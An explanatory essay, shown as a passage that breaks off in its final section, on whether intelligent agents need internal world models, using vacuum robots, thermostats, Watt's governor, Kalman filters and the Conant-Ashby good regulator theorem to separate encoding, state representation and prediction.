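# Does intelligent behaviour require an internal model of the world?

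## Policies, models and the question in dispute

An internal model is something inside an agent that represents part of the outside world and helps the agent choose what to do, such as a driver's memory of a street map. Psychologists, control engineers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether anything that behaves intelligently must have one. Some hold that an agent cannot act well in a world without a model of it. Others hold that a rule that maps sensations directly to actions can be enough, and that calling such a rule a model makes the word meaningless.

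The argument uses a handful of technical terms, which are easiest to learn on a small machine.

### A robot in two rooms

A robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with a kitchen and a bedroom. A door joins the two rooms directly, and a hall provides a longer route. The robot senses which room it is in and whether the floor there is dirty. It can suck, go through the door, go through the hall, or stay put. Each action changes the situation, and the robot then senses again. Dirt can fall in either room at any time, and the usual task is to visit the rooms in turn, as fast as possible, and remove any dirt. The set-up adapts the "vacuum world" from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence.

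The state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next. Here it consists of four facts: where the robot is, whether the kitchen is dirty, whether the bedroom is dirty, and whether the door is open. Each can take two values, so the flat has sixteen states. The state leaves out the colour of the walls, which has no effect on what happens next. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that a robot judging whether a drawer will open can ignore the drawer's texture but must keep track of the possibility that a latch is fastened.

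The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action, written $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. If the door is open, going through it puts the robot in the other room with probability 1. If the door is shut, the same action leaves the robot where it was. If a worn brush misses the dirt one time in ten, sucking leads to a clean floor with probability 0.9. These probabilities are facts about the flat and the robot's body, whether or not anything in the robot's program corresponds to them.

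The robot does not sense the whole state. It cannot detect dirt in the other room, and it cannot tell whether the door is open until it tries to pass. Engineers call this partial observability, and it means an agent may need to take its past into account. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's history, which is everything it has observed and done so far, to a probability for each action. The policy can ignore the rest of the history when the present observation is enough to decide what to do.

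One way to write the robot's policy is as a table.

| Room sensed | Floor sensed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Dirty | Suck |
| Kitchen | Clean | Go through the door |
| Bedroom | Dirty | Suck |
| Bedroom | Clean | Go through the door |

This is a reflexive policy: it maps current or recent input straight to action, without predicting the action's effects. It is crude, but it can be optimal. In the textbook's original version, clean squares stay clean, moving carries no penalty, and the robot earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps. Russell and Norvig state that under those conditions no agent has a higher expected score than the one that follows this table.

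The other way is to write a planner. Its program holds a floor plan (two rooms, one minute apart through the door and three through the hall), a list of what each action does, and a goal. At every step it works out where the possible sequences of actions would lead, picks the quickest one that serves the goal, and takes the first action in it. If the floor under it is dirty, the planner vacuums it; otherwise it goes to the other room through the door, which is quicker than the hall.

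The two robots therefore behave identically on the usual task, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching them do it. *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the agent function, the complete mapping from input histories to actions, from the agent program, the machinery that computes it. An outsider could in principle tabulate the function. Different programs can compute the same function, so good behaviour alone is weak evidence about what is inside the agent.

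Both robots also have to steer, which takes a third kind of mechanism, a feedback controller (older texts say "regulator"). Feedback control means acting on the measured difference between the actual state and the desired one. To run along a wall at a distance of 10 centimetres, the robot measures its actual distance, takes the difference from 10, and turns by an amount proportional to that difference. If each correction removes half the error, an error of 8 centimetres shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. The controller stores a single number, the strength of the correction, but an engineer may have needed a lot of knowledge to choose it. For systems that obey linear equations of motion, with a penalty that grows as the square of the error and of the effort, Zhu gives the best controller as the rule $a_t = -K_t s_t$, and computing $K_t$ takes the equations of motion as input. So the designer used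 a model, while the running controller only multiplies. People have long disagreed about whether such a device, a thermostat for example, contains a model.

### A shut door and a new goal

Now somebody shuts the door while both robots are in the kitchen. The planner tries the door, and its program predicts that the sensors will next report the bedroom, but they still report the kitchen. The planner removes the door from its floor plan, searches for a new route, and goes through the hall, losing a minute. The robot with the table still reads "kitchen, clean" after each attempt, so it keeps trying the door until somebody opens it.

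Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a similar result on a larger scale. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give directions in Manhattan. Its routes between any two points were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked a random 1% of the streets.

The two robots also differ in how easily they can be given a new goal. Suppose the owner wants the robot to clean both rooms once and then park in the kitchen. For the planner, the designer only has to change the stored goal. For the table, no action in the second row will work. If the robot goes through the door whenever the kitchen is clean, it never parks, and if it stays, it never reaches the bedroom. The right action depends on whether the bedroom has already been cleaned, which the sensors do not detect. The designer can fix this by adding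 one bit of memory, set when the robot finishes the bedroom, and separate rows for each value of the bit. Even when memory is not the problem, a new goal can require many changes to a reflexive policy. Russell and Norvig point out that an automated taxi's reflex rules for when to turn work for only one destination, and that a designer would have to replace them all to send it somewhere else.

Coping with the shut door does not necessarily require a model. A designer who foresees the problem can add a row: if the robot has just tried the door and is still in the kitchen, take the hall. A robot with no memory could instead toss a coin to choose between the door and the hall whenever it found the floor clean, and it would get out after two attempts on average. Russell and Norvig use random choice in the same way for a robot that cannot sense which square it is in.

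A large enough table can reproduce anything the planner does, since the planner's own agent function is such a table. But the table grows quickly with the length of the history. With four possible inputs at each step, there are about 1.4 million histories of up to ten steps. For chess, the textbook's estimate is at least $10^{150}$ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms. Since a table could produce the behaviour in principle, the claim that intelligent behaviour requires a model has to be about agents of a feasible size. These agents got their rules from a source such as a designer, evolution or learning, and they meet situations that nobody prepared them for.

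### Craik's model and Brooks's world

The classic case for internal models is *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943), which proposed that thought imitates the events it is about. On this account, a person reasons by translating an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back, for example by building a bridge or seeing that a prediction has come true. Craik thought machines already did the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations so that its output rose and fell with the tide at a given place. Craik defined a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter at the time.

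A model makes it easier to try things out. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary*, for example, tested a model of the ship in a tank. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions could likewise try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to future situations before they arose. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives much the same role to models in present-day artificial agents, where they let an agent test its options before taking an action with serious or irreversible consequences.

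Craik proposed this as a hypothesis. He allowed that minds may also work in other ways and called the physiological evidence scanty. In his best-known sentence, he lists what an organism could do if it had such a model. The list gives a reason to expect models in creatures that face novel and dangerous choices, but it does not show that a creature without one must act badly.

The opposing slogan, almost as well known, is "The world is its own best model". Brooks (1991) wrote it in *Intelligence Without Reason*, after some years of building mobile robots at MIT. Earlier robots had sensed their surroundings, built a model, planned inside the model and only then moved, and they were extremely slow. Brooks argued that complete models are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. An agent in continuous contact with its surroundings can look again instead of remembering. In his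 view, most of what people do all day is routine activity in a fairly benign world and involves little problem-solving.

The flat shows why this is appealing. The planner's floor plan records the door as it was, whereas a robot that senses the door directly can detect its current state. A robot that followed the wall whenever something blocked its way would trace the skirting board from the closed door to the opening of the hall, without a floor plan or a special row for doors. An onlooker might well think it had a map. Brooks warned about this mistake, saying that observers easily attribute more inner structure to a machine than it has.

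Brooks's position was less absolute than the slogan. He rejected the central, symbolic description of the world that artificial intelligence had traditionally used, along with explicit representations of goals, but he objected to critics who took him to ban all representation. He accepted partial models suited to particular tasks, said that a robot may sometimes need a map, and held that systems built his way could make predictions and plans. He also believed that his approach would extend to human intelligence, though he called that an empirical question. Craik described what a model would make possible, and Brooks denied that competence requires a complete one, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. They differ over how much of intelligence depends on trying things out in the head.

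### Learning with and without a model

The same division appears in theories of learning. In model-free learning, an agent learns directly which actions bring reward. In model-based learning, it learns how the world responds and works out its actions from that. A model-free robot vacuum cleaner would keep a score for each action in each situation and, after every attempt, move the score part of the way towards the reward it had just received. Suppose the door has a score of 10, the hall has a score of 5, and each attempt moves the score a tenth of the way. Once the door is shut and brings no reward, its score falls to 9, then 8.1, and drops below 5 only after the seventh failure, when the robot tries the hall. A model-based learner keeps counts of where each action has led. It can correct its entry for the door and work out the detour at once, if it gives a single observation enough weight.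 The model-free score is a forecast of a sort, since it estimates how much reward will follow, but it does not predict which situation will follow. Both labels describe methods of learning and do not settle what a large network trained by a model-free method may come to contain.

### Three claims under one word

The word "model" has not grown more precise since Craik. Zhu finds that "world model" is used for dynamics predictors, video generators and learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that orders models by the questions they can help answer. A lookup table holds fixed answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets,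 also shows where they will be tomorrow. Working out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. Mitchell adds that each of these is a tool for a user, and that nobody understands well what acts as the user inside a brain or a machine.

A model can contain many answers that the agent never uses. People who say that an agent "has a model" may be making any of three claims.

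The weakest claim is that the agent encodes information about the world, meaning that an outsider could work out facts from its policy or inner state, whether or not the agent uses them. Somebody who had never seen the flat could infer from the four-row table that the kitchen has a door with something worth cleaning behind it, though nothing in the robot makes that inference. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to its nest and still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. A biologist can identify an assumption in this routine, that a ball once grasped stays grasped, but the beetle shows no sign of keeping track of the ball.

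A stronger claim is that the agent has a state representation, an inner variable that stands for how the world is now and that the agent uses to choose actions. The vacuum cleaner with one bit of memory has this. If an engineer flipped the bit, the robot would park with the bedroom still dirty, which shows that the bit guides its behaviour. But the bit only records how the world is now, and the robot does not compute what would happen if it went one way or the other.

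Textbook vocabulary blurs the distinction between policies and models. Russell and Norvig call an agent "model-based" if it uses knowledge of how the world changes to keep track of what it cannot see, as when a taxi's program assumes that an overtaking car is closer than it was a moment ago. Such an agent may still choose its actions by a fixed rule, using its model to estimate the present state of the world without comparing possible futures.

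The strongest claim is that the agent has a predictive model, an inner process that predicts the likely result of an action and that the agent uses to choose what to do. Simulation means running that process forward over several steps without acting, which is what Craik had in mind and what the planner does with its floor plan. Here too, an agent can have a simulator without using it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that artificial agents with access to a simulator hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted its output.

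The stronger claims imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse. A planner has to start its simulation from some representation of the present, and that representation encodes information about the world. The four-row table encodes a little about the flat, and the one-bit robot keeps track of the bedroom, but neither predicts anything. Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from people citing evidence for encoding as evidence for prediction.

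The question for each theorem, experiment or trained network is therefore which of the three claims it supports. A proof that facts about the world can be reconstructed from an agent's policy supports encoding. If changing an internal variable changes the agent's choices in the expected way, that supports a state representation in use. Prediction is harder to support, because a detour taken at the first attempt counts as evidence only if other explanations have been ruled out. The agent may have had a table entry for the blocked route, chosen at random or followed a wall that happened to lead to the hall.

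## What would make a controller's internal state a model

In "Without models", a 2009 post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, the computer scientist Richard Kennaway argued that a device can hold something steady without containing a model of what it controls. He agreed that a controller can contain a model, and that its designer will have one. The long argument in the comments covered most of the positions philosophers have taken on the question, using household machines as examples.

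### Two simple controllers and one with a model

Kennaway's thermostat switches the heating on when its sensor cools to 20 degrees and off when it warms to 21. In many thermostats the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so it bends as it warms and opens a switch. The strip responds only to its own temperature. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside, and a candle next to the thermostat keeps the strip 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat still keeps the strip between 20 and 21 degrees, so the room settles between 15 and 16.

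A cruise control compares a car's speed with the speed the driver has set and opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall. One of the exercises in Kennaway's post asks how well such a rule works. Write $r$ for the set speed, $p$ for the actual speed, $o$ for the extra throttle and $d$ for the rate at which hills and wind change the speed:

$$o = c\,(r - p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = k\,o + d$$

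Here $k$ is how strongly the car responds to the throttle, and $c$ is the constant the designer chose. On a flat road with no wind, any error dies away exponentially at the rate $kc$. On a steady slope, the speed settles at $p = r + d/(kc)$. If a hill slows the car by 1 mile per hour every second and $kc$ is 2 per second, the car settles half a mile per hour below the set speed. The controller limits the error caused by hills and wind without measuring either.

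This works because the car responds quickly. Feedback does badly when the effect of an action shows up late, and the engineer Otto Smith devised the Smith predictor in the 1950s for that situation. Suppose the water in a shower takes ten seconds to travel from the valve to the thermometer. The water is at 30 degrees, the target is 38, and a feedback controller raises the valve setting once a second by half the measured error. The thermometer still reads 30 for the first ten readings, so the controller adds 4 degrees ten times, and the valve ends up sending out water at 70 degrees.

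A Smith predictor adds a component to the same feedback controller that calculates, from the settings so far, how hot the water leaving the valve should be. The controller acts on this calculated temperature, which rises from 30 to 34, 36 and 37, then levels off near 38. The device stores each calculated value for ten seconds, then compares it with the thermometer reading. If the boiler is weaker than assumed, the reading is lower than the stored value, and the device lowers its current calculated temperature by the difference.

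Kennaway accepted that the Smith predictor contains a model, though the feedback controller inside it does not. He used "model" to mean signals that the designer has arranged to relate to each other as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. The calculated temperature depends on the calculated effect of the valve in the way the real temperature depends on the real valve. He found no such signals in a thermostat or a cruise control.

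### What the critics replied

One commenter proposed a much weaker definition, under which a controller has a model of its environment if and only if the two share mutual information. If a room is equally likely to be at any of eight temperatures, identifying the temperature takes three bits. The thermostat's strip shows which temperature it is, so the strip carries three bits about the room. By this definition, even the cruise control has a model of the hill. Once the car has settled on the slope, the extra throttle is $o = -d/k$, so a passenger who knew $k$ could work out the steepness from the pedal's position.

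Kennaway answered that a thermometer on the wall carries the same information as the thermostat and controls nothing. The thermostat controls the temperature because it follows a rule, turning the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and that rule is not a model of anything. The comparison shows that information is not enough for control. The thermostat still needs the information, though, since it would let the room freeze or overheat if its temperature-sensing strip jammed.

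Other commenters claimed only that the temperature reading is a small model. One of them pointed out that a programmer would call any stored value a model if it reflects the state of something else and other parts of the program depend on it. Kennaway didn't mind people calling the curve of the strip a trivial model, with one variable and no further structure. But he objected to their using that concession to support the claim that controllers need models in the usual scientific and engineering sense.

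A third group pointed to the designer, who had to know that heating warms a room or tune the cruise control to the engine. One commenter argued that a device following someone else's rule uses that person's reasoning indirectly, much as people repeat an earlier decision without going through the reasons again. Kennaway replied that a designer's knowledge does not make a device a model, just as it does not make a hammer a model of a nail. The finished device works only by means of what the designer put into it, and that does not include the designer's reasons.

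The constant $c$ holds information about the engine only when we compare different kinds of car. Within a single car it never changes, so it shares no information with anything. Across many kinds of car, each with a cruise control tuned for it, the constant will vary with the engine, and an outsider could learn something about an engine from its constant. In that sense the rule contains the designer's knowledge, although the running device, like the wall-following robot, only multiplies an error by a constant.

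Late in the thread a commenter suggested that the two sides disagreed only about a word, not about any actual event in the design or working of a thermostat. That is true of the strip and the constant. But whether adding a component that predicts would change what the controller does is a question about mechanism, and in the shower it plainly does. In a later discussion, a critic of Kennaway's view imagined a thermostat with a camera that had learned that cocktail glasses mean a crowd is coming. The house has a heater and no cooling. If the penalty for an error is its square, a room that is exactly right before the party and 10 degrees too warm during it scores 100, while one that is 2 degrees too cool before and 8 too warm during scores 4 + 64 = 68. An ordinary thermostat cannot make that trade. Kennaway thought the scheme useless in practice, because a thermostat with a powerful enough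 heat source already does the job almost perfectly. This disagreement is about rooms and penalties, and measurement could settle it.

### The steam engine governor

Philosophers have had much the same argument about an older machine. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed while its load changes. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

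The standard equations, which Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) set out in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, tie the angle to the speed. At a steady speed,

$$\cos\psi = \frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2}$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between arm and spindle, $l$ the length of the arm, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\Omega$ the speed of the spindle. With arms half a metre long, about 50 turns a minute hold them at 45 degrees and about 60 turns hold them at 60 degrees. Anyone with a protractor could read off the speed.

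The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that Watt's steam-engine governor represents nothing, and that minds may work in the same way. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that would repeatedly measure the engine's speed, compare it with the target, calculate the change in steam pressure needed, and work out and make the valve adjustment to produce it. This device would need an internal figure for the speed. Watt's governor has no separate steps or figures, only parts that push on one another continuously. Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it, but he denied that the angle of the governor's arms fits this definition.

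In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, the philosopher William Bechtel answered four arguments by van Gelder. Van Gelder had observed that explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that talk of them adds nothing. Bechtel replied that these explanations use the idea without the word. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something that could. In Bechtel's view, a person who does not see that has not understood the device.

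Van Gelder had also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not make one represent the other, and that strictly there is no correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. Bechtel granted that correlation is not enough, but argued that the angle is a representation because another part, the valve, uses it. The lag does not rule this out, since a representation can be late or wrong. The strip in the thermostat beside the candle, for example, gives the wrong temperature for the room, but the switch still acts on it.

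Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the arms and the engine determine each other's behaviour at every moment, and that this relationship is subtler than "standing for". Bechtel saw no conflict between the two relationships, because one thing can stand in for another while they are coupled, and can help to produce a response that changes what it stands for.

When the engine runs steadily, the push of the steam must balance the load. In the simplified engine of the standard treatment, this gives $\cos\psi = G/k$, where $\psi$ is the resting angle of the arms, $G$ is the load and $k$ is a constant of the linkage. The resting angle therefore tracks the load exactly as well as it tracks the speed, so correlation alone cannot show which of them it represents. Bechtel can say that it represents speed because Watt put the arms there to regulate speed, but Kennaway would not count the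 designer's purposes as part of the device. If an identical governor had come together by accident, Kennaway would describe it the same way, while Bechtel would need some other history to give the arms their function.

*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people also resist Bechtel's view because the governor's parts all act on each other by force. People expect a representation to be something that a process reads, but the governor's arms pull on the valve. Force alone seems a poor reason to deny that the arms are a representation, since they could control the valve through a small electric signal without changing what the governor does.

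Bechtel makes a good case that the angle of the governor's arms is a representation. If a mechanic held the arms up by hand, the valve would close whatever the engine's speed, so the angle guides the response and counts as a state representation. Bechtel calls it very low-level and leaves open whether planning for absent things requires a higher kind. Neither he nor van Gelder thought that the governor predicts what the engine would do if the valve moved.

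### Five tests for a model

**Correlation** is the most permissive test. The strip, the arms and the cruise control's pedal all pass it, and so does a stone that warms up in the sun. Only something that varies independently of the thing in question fails. The test also can't account for error. Bechtel uses an example in the spirit of the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a radiation leak detector that has only ever given false alarms. Its alarms stand for leaks even though no leak has occurred. Correlations are still a useful starting point for scientists. Certain cells in a frog's retina fire when small blobs move across its view, but researchers call them bug detectors because of what the frog does next.

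**Structural match** requires relations among the inner variables to mirror relations among the outer ones, which is stricter than requiring one variable to vary with another. Craik required this, and Kennaway's requirement is close to it. In the Smith predictor, the calculated temperature depends on the valve settings in the same way the real temperature does. A thermometer preserves only order, with a higher column for a hotter room. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, puts thermometers in the same family as richer structural representations, as "one-dimensional" cases, which is a reason to treat the difference as one of degree.

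This test can be too lenient, because a sufficiently determined observer can find a matching structure almost anywhere. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, finds one in a bicycle spring and in a rock on a beach. The test can also be too strict. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, describes two kinds of "emulator", a component that receives a copy of the commands going to the body and produces the feedback the body would produce. An "articulated" emulator has a part for each important variable, such as a group of neurons whose firing rate corresponds to the elbow's angle, and the parts affect each other as the variables do. The other kind stores past commands and their results in a large table and looks up the closest entry. The table has no structure resembling an arm, yet it can predict the arm's movements well. Grush favours the articulated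 kind as an account of the brain but counts both as emulators. Stein (2004), in *If emulation is representation, does detail matter?*, objected that Grush's examples do not settle how much detail something needs to count as a representation.

Requiring that an internal state be **used** as a representation reduces the number of accidental matches. Bechtel's account has three parts: the thing represented, the representation, and a user that acts on it. On this account, a thermometer that nobody reads represents nothing until something uses it, for example to control a boiler. *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* (Pesonen, 2026) goes further and drops the requirement that a representation resemble its target. Scientists' models are often literally false descriptions of their targets, and they represent because someone can use them to reason about something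 too large, distant or awkward to study directly. On this view, almost anything can represent anything if it serves its user's purpose. But Pesonen's notion of use is much more demanding than Bechtel's, because it requires a user that can reason, which the valve of a steam engine cannot do.

On Thobani's account, a genuine model has variables that an agent uses to predict variables in the world, and the agent must be able to exploit the match between the two to succeed at some task. This rules out matches that exist only in an observer's interpretation. It also means that whether something is a model depends partly on who is using it. Thobani does not count every representation as a model, so the governor's arms could represent speed without being a model of the engine.

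Some controllers are borderline cases. Many cruise controls respond to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size. If the car is 4 miles per hour too slow and the error is shrinking by 2 miles per hour every second, a controller can act on 4 − 2 = 2, which is what the error will be in one second if the trend continues. The controller is then using a forecast, but the forecast only extends the current trend and would be the same whatever the controller was about to do. The Smith predictor calculates the effect of its own last setting, which is a prediction in the stronger sense.

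**Detachability** is whether the model can run while the thing it models is absent or cannot be sensed. *The middle distance* (2019) discusses a minimal case, an imaginary "super-sunflower". An ordinary sunflower turns with the light and stops when a cloud covers the sun. The super-sunflower keeps turning at a quarter of a degree a minute, so after a cloud of forty minutes it has moved the 10 degrees needed to face the sun again. Its inner process stands in for something it cannot currently sense, but it cannot work out what would happen if it turned the other way.

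### Running the model without the world

Grush builds his account of detachment on the Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating something from noisy measurements. He illustrates it with a ship's navigators. They take their last estimate of the ship's position, add the distance its engines should have carried it, and get a prediction. Then they take bearings on landmarks and adjust the prediction part of the way towards what the bearings suggest:

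$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K\,(\text{measurement} - \text{prediction})$$

The gain $K$ depends on how reliable the prediction is relative to the bearings. Say the ship's predicted distance from port is 10 miles and its distance based on the bearings is 12. In a sea with few currents but poor visibility, $K$ might be 0.25, which gives a new estimate of 10.5 miles. With strong currents and clear landmarks, $K$ might be 0.75, which gives 11.5 miles. The next cycle starts from the new estimate.

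At $K = 1$ the estimate depends only on the measurements, so a controller that relies on it is doing ordinary feedback control. At $K = 0$ the model runs without any correction from the measurements. Grush proposes that the brain contains such a model of the body, and that a person imagines a movement by setting the gain to zero and stopping the motor commands before they reach the muscles. The model then supplies the sensations the movement would have produced, so the person can try out the movement without making it.

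Detaching a controller from the system it controls would not be enough to simulate that system. Grush points out that a pilot who moves her hands and feet in an empty room gets no instrument readings back, and that she needs a flight simulator for that. Similarly, if someone unbolted Watt's governor and spun it by hand, its arms would rise, but nothing in it would show how an engine would have responded.

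Some evidence suggests that people have what Grush describes. Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan asked people to move a hand they could not see and then say where it was. People overestimated how far it had gone, and the overestimate grew with the length of the movement up to about one second, then shrank for longer movements. The three researchers, and Grush after them, attribute this to a Kalman filter. In their account, the brain has only its prediction early in a movement, so errors build up until feedback from the arm starts to correct them. The researchers argued that neither prediction alone nor sensation alone would produce this pattern. The experiment supports a predictive model that works together with the senses, but it does not show that the model can run without them.

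Phantom limbs come closer to that. Some people who have lost an arm can still feel themselves moving it. Others feel it as frozen, and they tend to be people whose arm was paralysed for a time before the amputation. Grush suggests that during the paralysis the emulator learned that no command produces movement, and kept predicting none after the arm was gone. He offers this only as a possible explanation, but if it is right, the model is still running without the arm it models.

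*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) proposes that, in such cases, it is reasonable to say that a system *has* a model if that hypothesis leads to testable predictions one would not otherwise have made. The hand experiment meets that standard. By contrast, an observer can describe the Watt governor as though it were drawing inferences about the engine, but Baltieri and colleagues treat this as the observer's description, not as a model the governor has.

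Thobani considers complete detachment a strong demand and thinks a weaker degree of independence might be enough. A controller that receives an error signal whenever it goes off course is never entirely cut off from the world, even if it runs on its own the rest of the time. It would be odd to disqualify such a system for this, since the navigators correct their chart at every cycle, and the chart would be a worse model of the voyage if they did not. Thobani cares more about whether the system's user can get predictions out of it. Still, some independence seems necessary, because a device that gets all its information from the world at that moment adds nothing to what its sensors supply.

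### The case for using the word generously

The strict definitions require a component that does the modelling. The best argument for a looser definition is that a system can behave identically without that component. A commenter on Kennaway's post made this point about controllers for linear systems with random noise and squared penalties. An ideal reasoner would keep a probability for every possible state of the system, update those probabilities with each measurement and choose the action with the lowest expected penalty. A linear controller with a few stored numbers can produce exactly the same outputs. If the ideal reasoner took over halfway through, it would need only those stored numbers from the old controller. The linear controller is therefore already doing all the information processing that matters to the outcome.

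A Kalman filter and the controller that steers the ship using the filter's estimates are a set of linear equations. An engineer can rewrite them in terms of new variables, each a mixture of the old ones, so that no variable is the ship's position and no line of the program is a prediction. The rudder still moves exactly as before. It is fairer to say that the rewritten program has the same model in a form that is harder to read. If we said it had none, whether a program has a model would depend on how somebody chose to lay out the equations.

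The argument works best for controllers that have some memory and is weaker for a bare rule such as $o = c(r - p)$. The same commenter noted that one linear controller can be the best possible for several different problems. A large constant may suit a weak engine, or a strong engine and a driver who minds small errors. To infer a description of the car from the constant, an outsider has to assume what the driver wants, and different assumptions lead to different descriptions. The rewritten Kalman filter has an inner state that tracks the ship's changing position, whereas the cruise control's constant doesn't track anything.

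Bechtel gives another reason for defining "representation" broadly. He thinks it plausible that elaborate representations developed from simple ones. If so, a definition that covers only the elaborate kind would hide their origins. This is a good reason to call the arm angle a representation, but it does not require calling it a model. The word "model" can then be reserved for systems that can predict what would happen in a hypothetical situation.

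A chess program that searches ahead is the clearest example of such a system. It stores the current position and rules for how each move changes a position, and it searches through moves and replies the way the robot with the floor plan searches through routes. It can do the same for an imaginary game. The programmer supplied the rules, so the program's model comes from a designer, as the thermostat's switching temperatures do, but the program, unlike the thermostat, computes with what it was given.

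The table applies the five tests to the machines discussed so far.

| | Correlation | Structural match | Use | Prediction | Detachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, though a candle can mislead it | One variable only | Yes, the strip works the switch | No | No |
| Watt governor | Yes, with a lag | Little beyond the link between angle and speed | Yes for Bechtel, no for van Gelder | No | No |
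| Smith predictor | Yes | Yes, between valve settings and temperatures | Yes | Yes, for the settings it has actually made | Partly: the model could run alone, but the device never tries out a setting |
| Kalman filter | Yes | Yes, though rewriting the equations can disguise it | Only if something acts on the estimate | Yes, one step ahead, to estimate the present | Yes, with the gain at zero |
| Chess program that searches | Yes, if somebody enters the opponent's moves | Yes, exactly | Yes | Yes, for moves nobody has made | Yes |

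## Theorems from control theory that every good controller is a model

If good control requires a model, we can know that a good thermostat or governor contains one without taking it apart. Engineers and mathematicians have offered several proofs of claims like this. The most famous comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that making a model is a necessary part of control, whereas earlier writers had treated it as one option among many. They concluded that the brain must model its environment. Researchers still cite the theorem to make claims about the brain. Thobani mentions a 2013 paper in which the psychologist Martin Seligman and three colleagues used it to argue that brains need models, meaning something that lets a person imagine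 possible futures.

### A proof in three kinds of weather

The theorem involves the system's state $S$, the controller's action $R$, and the outcome $Z = \psi(R, S)$, where $\psi$ is a fixed function. Each state occurs with a fixed probability. The designer chooses only the policy $p(r \mid s)$, the probability of each action in each state. Since the policy can depend on the exact state, the proof does not involve partial observability.

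Conant and Ashby count a controller as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the outcome is. It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby preferred it to the average size of the error because it also applies to non-numerical outcomes, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. Entropy doesn't depend on whether anybody wants the outcome, so a heating system that always held a living room at 60 degrees would have zero entropy, the best possible score. One defence of the choice, which Thobani reports, is that holding the outcome steady may be the hard part, and the user can then decide where to hold it.

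For example, a controller might regulate the temperature of a conservatory using a heater and a window. Frosty, mild and sunny days are equally likely. The table gives the temperature that each action produces on each kind of day.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty | Right | Cold | Cold |
| Mild | Hot | Right | Right |
| Sunny | Hot | Hot | Right |

Suppose the controller always opens the window on sunny days. On mild days it tosses a coin to choose between doing nothing and opening the window, and on frosty days it tosses a coin to choose between heating and doing nothing. The temperature is then right five times in six and cold one time in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits.

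The coin toss on frosty days raises the entropy because its two sides lead to different outcomes. If the controller heats on three frosty days out of four, the temperature is right eleven times in twelve and the entropy falls to 0.41 bits. If it heats on every frosty day, the entropy is zero. More generally, if a controller in some state chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal. So in an optimal controller, all the actions it might take in a given state lead to the same outcome.

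The coin toss on mild days passes this test, since doing nothing and opening the window both give the right temperature. The designer can replace the coin with a fixed choice, say doing nothing, without changing any outcome. Doing this for every state gives a controller that heats when it is frosty, does nothing when it is mild and opens the window when it is sunny. Its action is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$, and the entropy of the outcomes is still as low as possible. The proof therefore establishes only that at least one optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state.

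### From a function to a model

Conant and Ashby's title refers to "every good regulator", but the controller that tosses a coin on mild days is as successful as any, and its action is not a function of the weather. They conceded this in their comments on the theorem and dismissed such controllers as unnecessarily complex. "Complex" here means only that the controller makes random choices, and Thobani points out that a controller without randomness could well be harder to build than one with it.

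The word "model" is a bigger problem. Conant and Ashby wrote in their abstract that the best and simplest controller must be isomorphic with the system, which normally means that the two match one to one. But the function $h$ can send several states to the same action. The conservatory's controller could open the window on both mild and sunny days, and then nobody could tell which kind of day it was from whether the window was open. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) overlook this in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, where they propose the theorem as a basis for world models in artificial intelligence and describe good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between controller and system.

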